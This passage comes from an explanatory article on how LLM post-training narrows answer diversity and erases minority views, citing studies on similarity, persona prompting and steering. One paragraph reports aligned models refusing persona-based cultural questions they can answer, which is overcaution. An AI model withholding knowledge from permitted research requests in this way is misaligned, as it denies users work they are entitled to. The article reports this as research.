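This can't be the whole explanation. Mistral's developers say they tuned it with SFT and no reinforcement learning from human feedback, yet the tuned version also narrowed. The evidence is also mixed on when the narrowing happens. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, until 40% to 79% of the questions in one test got answers that all meant the same thing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports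 that the largest drop comes during SFT in some model families, and that some models give answers that are too varied.

### How alike are the answers?

The best-known study of this narrowing, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real users, collecting 50 answers to each. It converted the answers into vectors and measured the similarity of each pair on a scale where 1 means the same direction. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers called it a river, and a smaller group called it a weaver.

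Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the study had no suitable baseline. It used pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still exceeded a similarity of 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither study collected answers from people, so it is unknown how much more alike the models' answers are than those of a group of human writers.

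The river metaphor remained dominant, appearing in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models, compared with 90.2% of a set of answers that the original researchers supplied. Many rarer metaphors also appeared, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier, but many of these appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors to choose from. Among answers that gave just one metaphor, 85.1% used the river. This suggests that a rare idea is more likely to appear when the model writes a list.

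Another result from Jiang and colleagues is closer to the subject of values than the models' agreement on a river metaphor, which does little harm. They had 25 people judge each answer or pair of answers, and found that reward models matched the ratings less well where individual tastes differed, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. Such a reward model is a poor guide when a minority of users wants something different.

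### Small shares that grow

Sometimes what survives the narrowing was rare to begin with. Language models often write stories about a lighthouse keeper called Elias, a name that is rare in literature, on the web and even in post-training data. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, looked for the source of this pattern in OLMo 3. Of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data, about 3,053 contained at least one of 11 unusual words typical of this kind of story. They made up under 4% of the stories and less than a millionth of all training documents, but had a disproportionate influence on what the model wrote. Hamilton and Mimno wonder whether alignment training leads models to prefer the stories least likely to touch on anything unsafe, but nobody has tested this.

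Rare material also had large effects in the example of the three programmers and in Tice and colleagues' experiments, where synthetic documents made up about 1% of the tokens. A minority view could therefore become the default if the examples that shape the assistant happen to favour it.

An imbalance can also grow while a model learns from it. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, models leaned further than their training data on the questions it covered, by an average of 5.5 to 14.2 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the groups differed by party, education or religion. The pattern remained when the researchers used the models' full probabilities instead of their most likely answers, so the temperature effect alone doesn't explain it.

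SFT alone and training sequences ending in DPO exaggerated the imbalance most, while sequences ending in reinforcement learning exaggerated it least. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers followed the proportions in the data fairly closely. A late training stage can therefore magnify an imbalance that is already larger than the one in the pretraining corpus. Ceron and colleagues found such an imbalance in Olmo 3, where political text was more one-sided in the SFT data than in the pretraining data.

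The process can continue from one model to the next. If each model writes answers at a temperature of 0.5 and a developer trains the next model only on those answers, a 70/30 split becomes 84/16 in the first model's output, 97/3 in the second's and 99.9/0.1 in the third's. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that speakers of less common languages and marginalised communities may lose out first, because there is so little text about them. It also cites evidence that keeping the original human text in the mix makes the process much more stable.

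### Asking for the missing view

If a model still represents a minority view, users can try asking for it, though some ways of asking work better than others.

Researchers who use models in place of survey respondents usually ask the models to play individual people. Jang and colleagues tested this on 100 questions from OpinionQA. They described 100 people by race, sex, age, education, income and party, had GPT-4o answer as each of them, and compared the totals with Pew's results. The average distance from Pew's results was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when they asked GPT-4o once, without personas, how Americans would answer. Asking without personas still came closer when they drew the personas from the people who had answered each question.

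The personas did badly partly because their answers hardly varied. In a smaller test that put each question to each persona 50 times, 57% of the persona-question pairs produced the same answer every time. A description with six attributes stands for many people, who don't all agree, so its answers should vary even if a single person's might not.

Stereotypes can result when every persona gives its group's majority answer. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. The personas will show 100% support in the first group and 0% in the second. If the groups are the same size, overall support is still 50%, so a researcher who checks only the total will miss the error. Models can also understate differences between groups, which largely disappeared in a study cited by Jang and colleagues. The corpus may make either problem worse, since a model asked to speak as a member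 of a group has to rely on whatever text about the group survived filtering.

Varying the order of the options and the wording of the question from call to call reduced the personas' error by 21%. This adds no expense, but the error is still much larger than when the model is asked directly about the population. Some of the improvement may come simply from shuffling the options, which tends to push a model towards choosing each equally often.

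An international test gave a similar ranking. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compared models' answers with World Values Survey responses for 13 combinations of language and country. In three of the four models, asking for a forecast of what people there would say moved the answers towards the real ones most reliably. Role-play and telling the model where the user lives had weaker or less stable effects. The improvement was mostly on well-known cultural differences, such as religiosity and gender roles. The models still had difficulty with questions about democracy and trust in institutions, which suggests that they reproduce a country's broad reputation better than its people's opinions.

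Asking for a forecast may also avoid refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of 26 models, found that asking in the third person instead of through a persona lowered refusal rates in models with alignment training. It made almost no difference in base models and models with only SFT, which rarely refused. Where refusals fell, the model had the cultural knowledge, but training had restricted when it would use it.

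In *verbalized sampling*, the user makes an open-ended request and asks the model for several answers, with their probabilities, in one response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee and picking one at random according to the stated probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, which suggests that retraining isn't the only way to help.

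#### When asking stops working

All these methods assume that the model can still express the view. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested what happens to this ability when training favours one side. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural scale such as individualism and collectivism. They used SFT to train GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one end of each of six scales, and saved checkpoints during training.

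Early in the first pass through the data, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions, as intended. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly prompted to, including on subjects the training had left out, such as work and family. DPO and reinforcement learning had the same effect, and a weaker KL penalty made it stronger. The models kept the ability to take the other side longer in free text than in multiple choice, but it eventually declined in free text too.

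Dierking and colleagues then asked the models only to identify which answer matched a given perspective. On most questions where steering failed, the model could no longer do this, so refusal explains only a small part of the loss. In Llama, at least, brief training on recognising both sides raised the model's success at recognising and adopting them from near zero to more than 90%, and it mostly kept its new default. The recognition questions resembled the steering prompts, which may have made the recovery look more complete than it was.

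The training in this experiment was deliberately one-sided, while real post-training mixes many aims, so the result shows what can happen but doesn't measure how much today's assistants have lost. It still adds to the surveys, because a model might correctly predict that 30% of people hold a view and yet be unable to say what that view implies for a particular decision, which is what a user who holds it would want.

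### Narrowing on purpose

Few developers would want a model to voice every view as often as it appears online. People who write online are not a representative sample of the public, and some of what they write is false. If 30% of the pages about an illness recommended a useless treatment, a model that matched the corpus would recommend it to about three in ten patients. Even on questions of value, a person who asks for advice twice and gets opposite answers learns little about the range of opinion. Dierking and colleagues accept that post-training is meant to narrow a model's behaviour, making good responses reliable and bad ones rare.

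Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways a model can be pluralistic. It can set out the range of reasonable views in a single answer, adopt a particular view on request, or match a population's opinions over many answers. A model that always explains both sides of a question that splits people 70/30 does well at setting out the range of views but badly at matching the population. Poor results on OpinionQA therefore don't prove that a model serves minorities badly. Matching the population seems the least important of the three for an assistant talking with one person, but it matters much more to a researcher who uses the model to simulate a survey.

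The stronger objection to narrowing is that most users never ask for an alternative, so the default reaches far more people than any prompt does. A default is easier to defend if users can readily override it. For example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with meat as long as it changes the recipe when the user turns out to be vegan. Dierking and colleagues' experiments show that the training that sets a default can also make it harder to override, but the recovery in Llama suggests that developers don't have to accept this.

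They also propose a way to keep more than one view in the default. For questions where several views are reasonable, the developer chooses a target distribution q over the views and adds a penalty for departing from it. If ordinary training would lead to a distribution p over the views, the best compromise is

$$p^*(s)\;\propto\;p(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha}$$

where s is a view and α, between 0 and 1, grows with the strength of the new penalty. Suppose that ordinary training would produce a 99/1 split and the target is 70/30. An α of 0.5 gives about 94/6, and an α of 0.9 gives about 77/23. Within each view, the model still prefers the answers that earn the most reward, so the penalty doesn't force it to express the minority view badly.

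In two preliminary tests with a Llama 3 model, the method brought the model's answers on one cultural scale closer to the target, while the reward moved its answers on another scale to one side. The developer still has to decide which questions should have a target and whether that target should follow an opinion survey, an equal split or something else.
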